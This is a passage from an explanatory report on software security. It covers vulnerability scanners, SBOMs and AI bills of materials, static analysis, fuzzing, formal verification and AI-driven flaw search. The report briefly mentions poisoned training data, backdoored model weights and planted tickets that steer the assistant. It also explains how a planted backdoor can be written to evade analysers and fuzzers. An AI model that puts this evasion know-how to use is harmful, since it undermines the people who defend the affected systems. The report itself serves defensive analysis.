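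An obscure Python package in the utility's assistant may not belong to any of the three groups. The utility can email NIST to request enrichment, but using a scanner that also draws on OSV and distributors' advisories is more practical. Two security companies told IT Pro that the change would leave organisations with blind spots. Both sell products that could fill the gap, but NIST also concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

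Better CVE entries from software makers would also help, since the makers usually know which versions are affected. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA published a framework in September for improving CVE data.

### How far scanners agree

Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven scanners on 48 container images from Docker Hub, a public registry. A container image packs a program together with the system software it needs. They measured agreement between two sets of findings, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index:

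*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Agreement between two scanners is the number of findings both reported, divided by the number that at least one reported. Trivy and Grype, two free scanners, agreed most, at 69%. No finding appeared in all seven reports, and the reports' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 findings.

The scanners disagreed partly because they used different databases. Pairs that shared more databases agreed more, with a correlation of 0.88. Another reason was that the same flaw can have different names. One flaw in Jinja, a Python package for filling in text templates, has separate identifiers in the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories and the database of the security company Snyk. When Churakova and colleagues counted only findings with CVE numbers, agreement between Trivy and Grype rose to 76%, but agreement between most other pairs changed little.

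Measuring agreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so Bufalino and colleagues compared six scanning products with the security records of Debian and Alpine, two Linux distributions. They used 20 popular container images that came in both Debian and Alpine versions.

| Scanner | Debian: flaws found, of 261 | Debian: false positives | Alpine: flaws found, of 78 | Alpine: false positives |
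|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Anchore (maker of Grype) | 261 | 2 | 19 | 32 |
| Docker | 198 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 261 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Trivy | 261 | 2 | 11 | 0 |

Three scanners found every listed flaw in the Debian images. Amazon's and Microsoft's products did badly largely because they recorded incomplete or incorrect package information. For example, Debian builds several installable packages from one source package, and a scanner that records the wrong source package looks up the wrong entries. The numbers for Alpine are low partly because the standard was stricter. Alpine's records include packages that may be vulnerable but nobody has tested, while many scanners use only a list of confirmed cases.

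Bufalino and colleagues also had each scanner read SBOMs made by the others' tools. Many combinations found no flaws. Trivy, for example, finds none in the operating system's packages unless the SBOM has a special entry that names the operating system. This is dangerous for the utility because scanning a supplier's SBOM that the scanner can't interpret gives the same result as scanning one without known flaws. The utility can test for this by adding a package with a well-known flaw to a copy of the SBOM and checking whether the scanner reports it.

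Churakova and colleagues gave several scanners the same SBOM, found that the results still disagreed, and concluded that SBOM quality was not the explanation. But the shared SBOM may have caused new disagreements, because Grype's findings from Docker's SBOMs overlapped by only 7.6% with its findings from the images themselves.

The largest comparison is by Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*. They ran Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on 52,895 images, which account for about 85% of all recorded Docker Hub downloads. At least one scanner reported a known flaw in 96.3% of the images. All three scanners reported only 2.7% of the 80.7 million distinct findings, and 66.8% came from a single scanner.

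The true disagreement is probably smaller. Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because many copies of it were trying to use the same temporary files at once. Kapelinski and colleagues also don't describe merging different names for the same flaw, so a flaw that all three scanners found could count as two or three findings.

Scanners' results match much more closely when the scanners start from a precise list of packages. For *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) made SBOMs from the lock files of open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Grype reported 5,615 flaws and Trivy 5,555, and their results matched almost perfectly in the projects the researchers examined closely. A second scanner would therefore add little for the utility's Python packages if a lock file lists them, but could add much more for the Linux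 packages in a container image.

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two scanners with different databases, since the best single scanner produced only 66.9% of all findings. Nobody checked whether those findings were real, so the third that this scanner missed may include many false positives. Kapelinski and colleagues also found practically no correlation between an image's downloads and its number of reported flaws, so choosing popular images is no substitute for scanning.

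### Reachability analysis

A flaw often affects only a few functions in a package, and a program that uses the package may never call them. A reachability tool checks this by building a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and following the calls from where the program starts. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the tool removes the alert or lowers its priority.

Zhou and colleagues examined 113 alerts in 16 projects by hand and confirmed nine. They count the other 92% as false positives, but unlike the alert for gaugelib, most of these had the correct package and version, and the project didn't use the vulnerable code. One Ruby project had ten alerts about web attacks because it included a large library, but it used only a few unrelated functions from that library. Checking for calls to the vulnerable functions reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed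 flaws. In a separate test on 12 projects in the Go language, an automatic tool reduced 121 alerts to 31.

Another tool, VulTracer, removed 94% of the false positives from npm's built-in scanner, according to *SCARVA* (2026). But even when a program can reach vulnerable code, an attacker may not be able to exploit it. *SCARVA* describes how the MongoDB database can reach vulnerable compression code but never selects it under its default settings.

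*VEX-Bench* (2026), however, tested two reachability tools on 30 Go cases and found that they still couldn't reliably separate real problems from false alarms. In 70% of their remaining false positives, the program could not reach the vulnerable code. Zhou and colleagues relied on their tool's verdicts, so the 31 alerts left in their test may also include false alarms.

The opposite error, dismissing a flaw that an attacker can reach, is more dangerous. A Python program can choose a function by name while it is running, or load an extra module named in its settings, and the tool may make this error if the call graph lacks such a call. Zhou and colleagues left these techniques out of their study. A verdict can also become outdated when a programmer adds a call to the vulnerable function.

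Reachability tools also need data on which functions contain the flaw. Go's vulnerability database lists these functions reliably, but most advisories for other languages mention them only in ordinary text, if at all.

A call graph doesn't help against a package like dateline, because malicious code can run without the program calling it, as it did in the agent-framework attack. The utility should remove any package reported as malicious, even if a reachability tool finds no calls to it.

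### VEX statements

A supplier who has examined a flaw can publish the result as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. The statement names the product and the flaw and gives a status, such as "affected", "not affected" or "fixed". A scanner can read the statement and hide the alert. The distributor of gaugelib could use a VEX statement to declare its version fixed.

Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is a format for communicating a judgement, not for verifying it. A supplier has some incentive to declare a product unaffected, because it then doesn't have to produce an update. A statement that is correct for the product as supplied can also be wrong for a particular customer. Suppose the gateway's supplier declares it unaffected by the flaw in pumpchart because the gateway never calls the vulnerable function. If the utility's programmers then write an add-on that calls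 the function, the scanner will still hide the alert. The utility should accept statements only for the exact version it runs, require a reason for each, and keep the hidden alerts in a list that someone reviews.

Some scanners produce their own VEX files, which differ from a supplier's declaration. Churakova and colleagues found between 1,266 and 7,767 flaws with the status "affected" in the same 32 randomly chosen images, depending on the scanner. A scanner's automatic status deserves no more trust than its ordinary alerts.

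### Bills of materials for software and AI

An SBOM is most useful after the scan. When a new flaw becomes public, the utility can search its stored SBOMs for the affected package within minutes instead of inspecting every machine. Bufalino and colleagues note that a US executive order and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act require companies to share SBOMs with customers or regulators.

An SBOM's completeness depends on the files a tool uses to generate it. The requirements file for OpenAI's gym, a Python library for training AI systems, lists 15 packages. Two SBOM tools found only the five with exact version numbers. After Zhou and colleagues created a lock file, both tools found 32 packages, including those that the original 15 depend on.

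In their larger test, the researchers checked the tools' SBOMs against the lock files and found them 100% accurate. This shows only that the tools copied the lock files accurately. A package like smallzip would be missing from both the lock file and the SBOM.

CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used SBOM formats, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Some proposals for AI bills of materials also include prompts. Such a list would give the utility a better but still limited record of its assistant.

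| Entry | Use | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and hash | Find every system that uses a model after someone discovers a backdoor in it | That the weights contain no hidden behaviour |
| Original model before fine-tuning | Trace a problem from one model to others made from it | That the supplier really started from that model |
| Training datasets | Find models trained on a source that later turns out to be poisoned | That the list is complete, or that every document is harmless |
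| Standing instructions and templates | Notice an unauthorised change | What the model will read later, such as a planted ticket |

A supplier could truthfully list a large collection of web pages without knowing that it contains 250 poisoned documents. As with packages, a signature shows only who made the list. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the utility can't calculate the model's hash and has to trust the provider to announce any change.

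### A scan with no alerts

A report of "no known vulnerabilities" means that the scanner's copy of the databases that day had no entry matching the components it recognised. If the utility updates ticketreader and accepts the distributor's VEX statement for gaugelib, the next scan of the five packages will raise no alerts, although smallzip, pumpchart and dateline are as dangerous as before.

Another scanner might not have given a clean result. Churakova and colleagues included eight images that Docker Hub had listed as free of known vulnerabilities. All seven scanners found vulnerabilities in this group, and their averages imply totals from one to 1,298, depending on the scanner. A useful scan report therefore names the scanner, its databases and their dates, and lists any components the scanner could not check. The utility's build pipeline also has to treat a scan error as a failure, because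 it can otherwise look like a scan that found no vulnerabilities.

For a backdoor that nobody has reported, a clean scan is no evidence either way. The chance that the release contains a backdoor, given that the scan raised no alert, is

P(backdoor | no alert) = P(no alert | backdoor) × P(backdoor) / P(no alert).

The scanner looks only at the package's name and version, and the database has no entry for either a harmless release or an unreported backdoor. Both are therefore equally likely to produce no alert. If the utility estimated the risk of a backdoor in dateline at one in 10,000 before the scan, its estimate should be the same after a scan with no alert.

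A clean scan is slightly more informative when the release has been out for a few days. If researchers reported half of all backdoors within three days, a clean scan of a three-day-old release would halve the risk to about one in 20,000.

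## What code analysis and testing can prove

The researcher who reported the flaw in pumpchart can't have found it with a dependency scanner, because no database listed it yet. Three kinds of program help people look for such unknown flaws. Static analysers read code without running it, dynamic scanners send test requests to a running system, and fuzzers run a program millions of times on altered inputs. When one of these tools finds a flaw, a person can usually check it, but it is harder to know what to conclude when the tool finds nothing.

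### Following input through the code

Many static analysers track untrusted data from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink, an operation that could be dangerous with the wrong data. Suppose the utility's gateway looks up pressure readings like this:

```python
pump = request.args["pump"]
query = "SELECT pressure FROM readings WHERE pump = '" + pump + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The analyser marks `pump` as untrusted because the first line takes it from a web request. The second line builds `query` from `pump`, so the mark spreads to `query`. The third line sends `query` to the database, which is on the analyser's list of sinks, so the analyser reports a possible SQL injection. A quotation mark in the pump's name could end the quoted text early, and the database would then treat the rest of the name as part of the command.

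The programmers could number the pumps and change the first line to `pump = str(int(request.args["pump"]))`. Python's `int` accepts only a whole number and otherwise stops with an error, so no quotation mark can get through. An analyser that has a rule for `int` removes its mark from the value and raises no alert. If the programmers write their own checking function instead, the analyser may not recognise it and may report a flaw that no longer exists. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) uses a similar pair of examples and explains that most analysers deliberately report suspicious code rather than risk missing a real flaw.

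The same harmless patterns repeatedly cause false alarms. In a set of Java projects that Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined in *Memoir*, more than 30% of the alerts about cross-site scripting (an attack that plants a script in a web page) came from one pattern, in which the web framework had already neutralised the special characters.

An analyser can also lose track of data, for example when the gateway stores a pump's name in a file that another program reads the next day. It may also miss a name that the assistant's model chooses for a tool request after reading a ticket that an outsider wrote. If the analyser's list of sources includes web requests but not the model's output, it will treat that name as trusted and raise no alert.

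### Testing a running system

A dynamic scanner would test the pump lookup by sending it a name with a quotation mark and examining the response. A database error suggests that the name reached the database as part of a command. The scanner doesn't need the source code, but it tests only the functions it can reach, and it couldn't reach the pump lookup without a technician's login. *Evaluating security vulnerabilities in web-based Applications using Static Analysis* (Nnaemeka and Ehichoya, 2022) cites evaluations in which two web scanners covered less than 20% and false positives reached 35% and 40% in two cases. Those figures are second-hand and too old to describe current products.

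Fuzzing suits code that reads complicated files, such as smallzip, the decompression code that a programmer copied into the gateway. The programmer first writes a harness, a short program that passes a file to smallzip, and supplies a few valid compressed files. The fuzzer then repeats these steps, often thousands of times a second:

1. It picks a file from its collection and mutates it, for example by changing a few bits or repeating a section.
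2. It runs smallzip on the new file and records the coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran.
3. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.
4. If the program crashes or a sanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the file for a person to investigate. A sanitizer is a check built into the test version of a program that notices errors such as reading outside the permitted memory.

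The third step makes the search much faster than guessing. A random file would almost always fail smallzip's first format check. By keeping files that get a little further than before, the fuzzer can get past one check after another.

Static analysis and fuzzing tend to find different flaws. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, ran five static analysers and 13 fuzzers on more than 100 known memory flaws in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers mostly found the same flaws, while the static analysers' results varied more. The two groups' findings hardly overlapped, and no tool found most of the flaws. The utility would probably benefit more from adding a static analyser to a fuzzer than from adding a second fuzzer.

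### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

A bug finder is sound for a given kind of flaw if it reports every flaw of that kind. It is complete if every flaw it reports is real. With *F* for the set of real flaws and *R* for the set of reported ones, soundness means *F* ⊆ *R* and completeness means *R* ⊆ *F*. (Some authors use the two words the other way round, so a buyer should ask what a vendor means by them.)

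A tool can be sound simply by flagging every line of code, or complete by never reporting anything. A fuzzer that reports only crashes it can reproduce is close to complete for crashes but far from sound. When a sound analyser reports nothing, that proves the program has no flaws of the kind it checks for. Most static analysers in everyday use are neither sound nor complete, because their makers accept some missed flaws and false alarms to keep the tools fast and the reports short.

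The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program behaves in a given way. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. Suppose a perfect analyser could tell whether any program ever sends an unsafe command to a database. For any program *P* that never uses a database, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then sends an unsafe command. The new program sends the command only if *P* finishes. The analyser could therefore tell, for every such *P*, whether it finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

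So every analyser must fail on some programs, by raising a false alarm, missing a flaw, giving no verdict or never finishing. The theorem doesn't limit how rare those programs are, so a tool could still be right about nearly all the software people actually write. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but usually far too many to check one by one.

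The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. In the corrected pump lookup, for example, the result of `str(int(...))` contains only digits and perhaps a minus sign, so it can't end the quoted text. This argument covers every possible request, which testing can't do.

### Proving a program correct

Formal verification extends this kind of argument to whole programs. Developers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do, and prove that the code meets it. A computer checks each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers announced in 2009 that they had proved that about 8,700 lines of C code met a specification.

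A proof covers only the properties in the specification, as Böhme (2018) notes in *Assurance in Software Testing*. Suppose the utility proves that no request can alter the gateway's database command. A billing clerk could still read the pressure data of every pump, because the specification doesn't restrict who may request it. The utility could add a rule that the gateway returns a document only to people on its access list. If someone then put the wrong contractor on the list, the gateway would send the contractor the network diagrams and still meet its specification.

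A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it. The argument for the pump lookup assumes that `int` works as documented and that the Python interpreter and the processor run the code correctly. The original seL4 proof assumed a correct compiler and correct hardware. If an intruder published a backdoored version of the gateway's database package, the lookup proof would remain mathematically valid, but one of its assumptions would be false on the utility's server.

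Verification is therefore most practical for a small, stable component with a clear task, such as the gateway's permission check. It can't show that the assistant's answers are right, because nobody can precisely specify the correct answer to every question about a pump.

### Results on artificial and real code

Organisations rarely verify their own software, so they mostly rely on analysers that make errors. Researchers judge an analyser's accuracy by its precision (the share of its alerts that point to real flaws) and its recall (the share of real flaws that it finds).

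In *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024) tested eight tools on Juliet, a NIST collection of artificial Java code that covers 112 types of weakness and has, by their count, more than 183,000 test cases. Each case is a short piece of code that either contains a particular flaw or does the same job without it. According to the tools' documentation, the eight together should have recognised 79 of the 112 types. They recognised 38, with one correct alert enough for a type to count, and no single tool recognised more than 12.

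Among the flaw types it could recognise, the best tool found 57.9% of the flaws and raised no false alarms. The other seven tools found 12.4% to 51.8%, with precision of 26.7% to 93.3%. Esposito and colleagues conclude that missed flaws are a bigger problem than false alarms, contrary to the tools' reputation.

However, their scoring made the tools look more precise. If a tool reported the wrong kind of flaw in a harmless piece of code, they counted the result as correct because the code was meant to test for only one kind, although a programmer would still have had to read the alert.

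Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies which reported that false alarms often make up more than half of the warnings on real projects. In their own test, CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, raised 865 alerts in 120 real Java projects, and 95.66% were false. They judged the alerts against a benchmark's record of known flaws, so they may have counted some alerts about real but unrecorded flaws as false.

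CodeQL also missed most of the known flaws in two other tests. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that CodeQL found 20% of a set of CVEs, with an average precision of 5.5%. In *QLPro* (2025), CodeQL's official rules found 24 of the known flaws (38.7%). Both papers promote tools that use language models to improve on CodeQL, so the researchers had a reason to choose tests on which CodeQL does badly.

Artificial and real code differ in ways that help explain these results. In an artificial case, the path from source to sink is usually short and the harmless version contains an obvious fix. In a real project, the data may pass through a dozen files, and the check that makes it safe may be inside a framework that the analyser can't interpret. Flaws are also far more common in artificial collections. In Juliet, an average of 34% of the cases for each weakness type are flawed, whereas most functions in a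 real program are harmless.

Some artificial tests produce many false alarms. Ameen and colleagues ran the analyser Semgrep on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 artificial Java cases, and counted 560 false alarms. That number depends on how many harmless cases resemble flawed ones, so a buyer can't compare precision figures from different benchmarks. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 survey of 246 static security analysers, found that researchers had tested nearly all of them on custom benchmarks. Researchers claimed to have found at least one exploitable flaw with only 11.8% of the tools.

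*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports the largest recent test on real code, which used 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half taken before a security fix and half after it. A snapshot counted as flagged if the analyser raised any relevant alert in the files that the fix changed. A useful analyser should flag many more of the snapshots taken before a fix than of those taken after it.

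| Analyser | Flagged before the fix | Flagged after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 version | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 version | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 version | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 version | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 version | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 version | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Of the tools tested, only the 2024 version of Infer, an analyser from Meta, did better than chance at telling flawed snapshots from repaired ones. The 2026 version of CodeQL flagged nearly three times as many flawed snapshots as the 2021 version, but also nearly three times as many repaired ones.

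This is a demanding test because the repaired code differs from the flawed code by only a few lines and may contain other real flaws, so the alerts could be more useful than they appear in the table. But the first column probably overstates how many known flaws the tools found, since any alert in the right file counted. When Tang and colleagues examined projects whose scores fell sharply from one year to another, only six of 39 CodeQL alerts and two of 620 Infer alerts touched a line that the fix changed. They selected extreme cases, so these proportions may not be typical.

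They also found that Semgrep reported errors reading the code or timed out in 79% of cases, although every run ended with a success status. As with a dependency scan, the utility has to check how much of its code the analyser processed before relying on a report with no alerts.

### Why rare flaws produce mostly false alarms

Even an analyser with much better error rates would produce mostly false alarms if flaws were rare enough. Suppose the gateway and its packages contain 10,000 functions, of which 1% are vulnerable. The analyser detects 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

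Of the 100 vulnerable functions, the tool flags 80 and misses 20. Of the 9,900 harmless functions, it flags 495. The utility receives 575 alerts, of which 80, about 14%, are real. The term "false-positive rate" can be misleading here because it can mean either the share of harmless functions that the tool flags (5%) or the share of alerts that are false (86%).

In general, if a share *p* of functions is vulnerable, the tool detects a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *f* of harmless functions, the probability that an alert is real is

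P(vulnerable | alert) = *d p* / (*d p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

The next table keeps *d* at 80% and *f* at 5% and changes only *p*.

| Vulnerable functions | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2,720 | 330 | 89% | 680 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% | 2 |

The top row uses Juliet's average share of flawed cases. With the same error rates, an analyser would look precise on such a collection and very imprecise on a real program. Prevalence can't explain CodeQL's low recall on real CVEs, though, because *d* doesn't depend on *p*. Real flaws must also be harder for CodeQL to detect than 80% would suggest.

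An earlier survey that Hassler and colleagues cite found that developers want fewer than 20% of alerts to be false. If 1% of 10,000 functions are vulnerable and the analyser detects 80% of those, meeting that target would allow no more than about 20 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless functions. The analyser's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

A second analyser with the same error rates would let the utility reduce either false alarms or missed flaws, but at the expense of the other. If the two tools made their errors independently and the utility read only the alerts they agreed on, it would have about 89 alerts, 64 of them real, but would miss 36 flaws instead of 20. If it read every alert from either tool, it would miss only four flaws but have about 1,061 alerts to read. Real analysers often miss the same flaws, so the second tool would probably find fewer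 new ones than these figures suggest.

Of the 9,425 functions without an alert, 20 are vulnerable, so the scan also lowers the risk for any one function in this group from 1% to about 0.2%. This helps the utility decide which function to review next, but the program still contains 20 flaws after the utility has repaired all 80 that the scan reported.

### The residual risk after fuzzing

An organisation that fuzzes its software has to decide when to stop. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices under IEC 62443-4-2, part of a series of standards for industrial control systems. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the company's staff decided mainly from experience.

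He proposes instead to estimate the residual risk, the probability that the next input will reveal a flaw when none has so far. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Ecologists also use the method to estimate how many species in a forest they have yet to see.

For a fuzzer, a "species" can be a path through the program's code. Suppose each of *n* inputs follows one path, and *f*₁ is the number of paths that the fuzzer has seen exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input will follow a new path is

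*U* = *f*₁ / *n*.

If we pick one of the *n* inputs at random and treat it as the last, its path would have been new only if no other input took the same path. The chance of picking such an input is *f*₁/*n*. If the fuzzer has seen no crash so far, any path that crashes must also be new, so the probability that the next input causes a crash is no higher than the probability that it takes a new path.

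Böhme's *STADS* (2018) gives a worked example. After 12 hours, a fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and had seen 447 paths exactly once, so *U*, the probability that a single input would find a new path, was about 7 in a million. At this fuzzer's average speed of about 1,500 inputs a second, that meant a new path roughly every minute and a half. Twelve hours later, *U* had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

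The estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that it is often much too high when testers count small blocks of code instead of whole paths. In their invented example, the hundredth input reaches a new part of the program and runs about 1,000 new blocks. The estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one block that no other input ran. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives a more sensible estimate of 3%.

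A fuzzer that learns from coverage can cause the opposite error, making the estimated risk too low. The formula assumes that each input has the same chance of finding a flaw, but this kind of fuzzer gets better at finding flaws as its collection of inputs grows. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, warn that an engineer who stops when the simple estimate looks low enough may have needed to run the fuzzer many times longer. The upper bound of 3/*n* used earlier for failed probes of the assistant also assumes that the chance of finding a flaw stays constant.

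Even a perfect estimate would apply only to this fuzzer and harness. It would leave out flaws that no input from the harness can reach and flaws that the fuzzer can't recognise, such as a permission check that lets the wrong person in without causing a crash. Böhme limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

As with the probes of the assistant, a deliberate attacker doesn't have to choose inputs at random. Suppose smallzip contains a flaw that appears only when a certain eight-byte field has one particular value, and the fuzzer can't approach that value step by step. A random guess would be right about once in 1.8 × 10^19 tries. The fuzzer could run for years without finding the flaw, and an estimate of residual risk close to zero would be correct for its random inputs. Someone who reads the source code can see the required value and trigger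 the flaw on the first try.

### Code written to look innocent

A backdoor's author can exploit all these limits. Static analysers look for patterns that programmers produce by mistake, such as untrusted text in a database command, and a backdoor may contain none of them. Suppose an intruder adds a line to the gateway's code that gives one extra account access to all documents, and labels that account "maintenance". The line is valid code and works as intended. To recognise it as a backdoor, a reviewer would have to know that the utility never approved the account.

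Fuzzers have the same difficulty because they usually recognise flaws by crashes and sanitizer reports, and a well-made backdoor causes neither. *ROSA* (2025), a tool that uses fuzzing to look for backdoors, therefore adds a check that compares a program's behaviour on related inputs. The paper describes research on finding backdoors in code as scarce.

The fuzzer also has to activate the backdoor before any check can notice it. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) measured coverage for 337 code changes in 12 open-source projects. On average, fuzzing reached only about 32% of the lines, mainly because the projects' harnesses were limited. A backdoor can also require a secret key, as the one in XZ Utils did, which a fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing. The paper notes that code fuzzing never reaches can attract attention in coverage reports, and suggests that this may be why the XZ attackers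 disabled the project's automatic fuzzing.

An intruder can also plant an ordinary vulnerability. *ROSA* notes that an exploitable bug can serve the same purpose as a backdoor. A missing length check in smallzip would look the same whether it was deliberate or a mistake. A static analyser or fuzzer might find it, but the discovery wouldn't show whether the programmer meant harm.

The detection rate for accidental flaws is a poor guide to the chance of catching a planted one. In the example with 10,000 functions, the analyser found 80% of the flaws because the programmers hadn't tried to evade detection. An intruder who can run the same analyser can test versions of a planted flaw and submit one that raises no alert, so the 80% rate doesn't apply to it. A second analyser that the intruder doesn't know about could still find the flaw, and so could a reviewer who asks what each changed line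 is for.

Formal verification can catch a backdoor even when the code looks ordinary. If the specification says that only accounts on the approved list may read a document, the proof will fail for a gateway that also admits the maintenance account, whether someone added that account by mistake or on purpose. The utility could keep its permission check short enough to verify formally, or at least short enough for two people to read line by line. The packages around the check would still be a weak point, since they run with the gateway's rights and can bypass the check.

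## Vulnerability search by AI models

A language model can do part of a static analyser's work and part of a human reviewer's. It can read a function, identify something the programmer may have overlooked, and write a test to check. In 2026, AI companies and their customers searched more than a thousand programs this way. The models produced far more reports than people could review, and security researchers disagree about how many of the reports matter.

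### From suspicion to report

Suppose the utility asks a model to examine smallzip, the gateway's copied decompression code. Systems differ, but a typical search goes like this:

1. The model reads the code and notes places where something could go wrong. In smallzip, it notices that the program copies a block of data whose length comes from the compressed file, and it finds no check that the block fits in memory.
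2. It writes a test, here a compressed file that states a false length and a short program that passes the file to smallzip.
3. It runs the test with a sanitizer switched on. If no error appears, it changes the test or drops the suspicion.
4. It compares the remaining findings and merges those that describe the same flaw. Some systems also have a second model try to refute each finding.
5. It writes a report with instructions for reproducing the error, and perhaps a patch. The system can check the patch by running the same test again along with the project's ordinary tests.

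A Microsoft tool took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, according to an editorial in the Times Leader, a Pennsylvania newspaper.

A crash that others can reproduce is much better evidence than the model's opinion, because Smallzip's programmer can run the test file and see the error without trusting what the model wrote. But the crash doesn't prove that the flaw is a vulnerability. An attacker may have no way to get such a file to the program, or the test may call a function with values that the real program never uses.

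Many flaws don't cause a crash. If the gateway shows network diagrams to a billing clerk, the program runs normally, and the model can recognize the flaw only by applying the rule that clerks shouldn't see diagrams. The same is true of flaws in a program's design or its business logic, the rules it applies to its task, such as requiring two signatures before anyone closes a safety ticket. If the utility writes its rules down, the model can log in to a test system as a clerk and request a diagram, and a successful request is as easy to reproduce as a crash. Otherwise, the model has to infer what the utility intended.

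Anthropic (2026) lists 95 public CVE entries for flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software. About two-thirds are memory errors, such as writing outside the permitted area. Anthropic classifies only five as bypassed logins or broken permissions, though one of them let a stranger become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat. The models can evidently find such flaws, but the list can't show how many they miss. The list also includes many programs in C, where memory errors are common.

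### The AI Cyber Challenge and newer tests

Measuring how many flaws a system misses requires knowing how many there are. For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs. Seven teams' systems then searched the programs and wrote patches without human help.

DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four in five, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA hadn't planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The flaw counts combine all seven teams' results, so an organisation using only one of the systems would have found fewer. The planted flaws also resembled ordinary programming mistakes that a suitable input could trigger, and the method described above is well suited to finding such mistakes.

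Models have improved since then, but the newer results are harder to interpret. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations. This shows that the model can carry out a long attack, but it doesn't measure what share of a program's flaws the model would find.

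With Mythos Preview, Mozilla patched 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in version 148. Part of the gain may come from better tools around the model. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers built the search on top of their existing fuzzing system. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the number fixed.

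### Project Glasswing's disputed figures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source programs, and publishes the results in a dashboard and a ledger. The dispute over Glasswing is mostly about these open-source findings.

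The largest figure on the dashboard, 37,966, is the number of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone has checked them. The ledger has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Until a waiting period ends, an entry shows little more than a hash of the finding's details. Readers can later use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details, but it doesn't reveal what the flaw is.

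*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. The percentages below are calculated from VulnCheck's counts and those in a press report on its analysis.

| Ledger status | Number | Share of all candidates | Share of ledger entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 100% | |
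| All ledger entries | 7,349 | 19.4% | 100% |
| Duplicates | 1,654 | 4.4% | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Remaining entries | 5,276 | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| Remaining: reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 66.2% |
| Remaining: not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Remaining: marked fixed | 217 | 0.57% | 3.0% |

Poireault (2026) gets two percentages wrong in the press report *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Poireault gives the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13% of the 5,276 remaining entries, but they are 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates. Poireault also puts the 217 fixed flaws at less than 0.5% of the total, but they are 0.57%. The report
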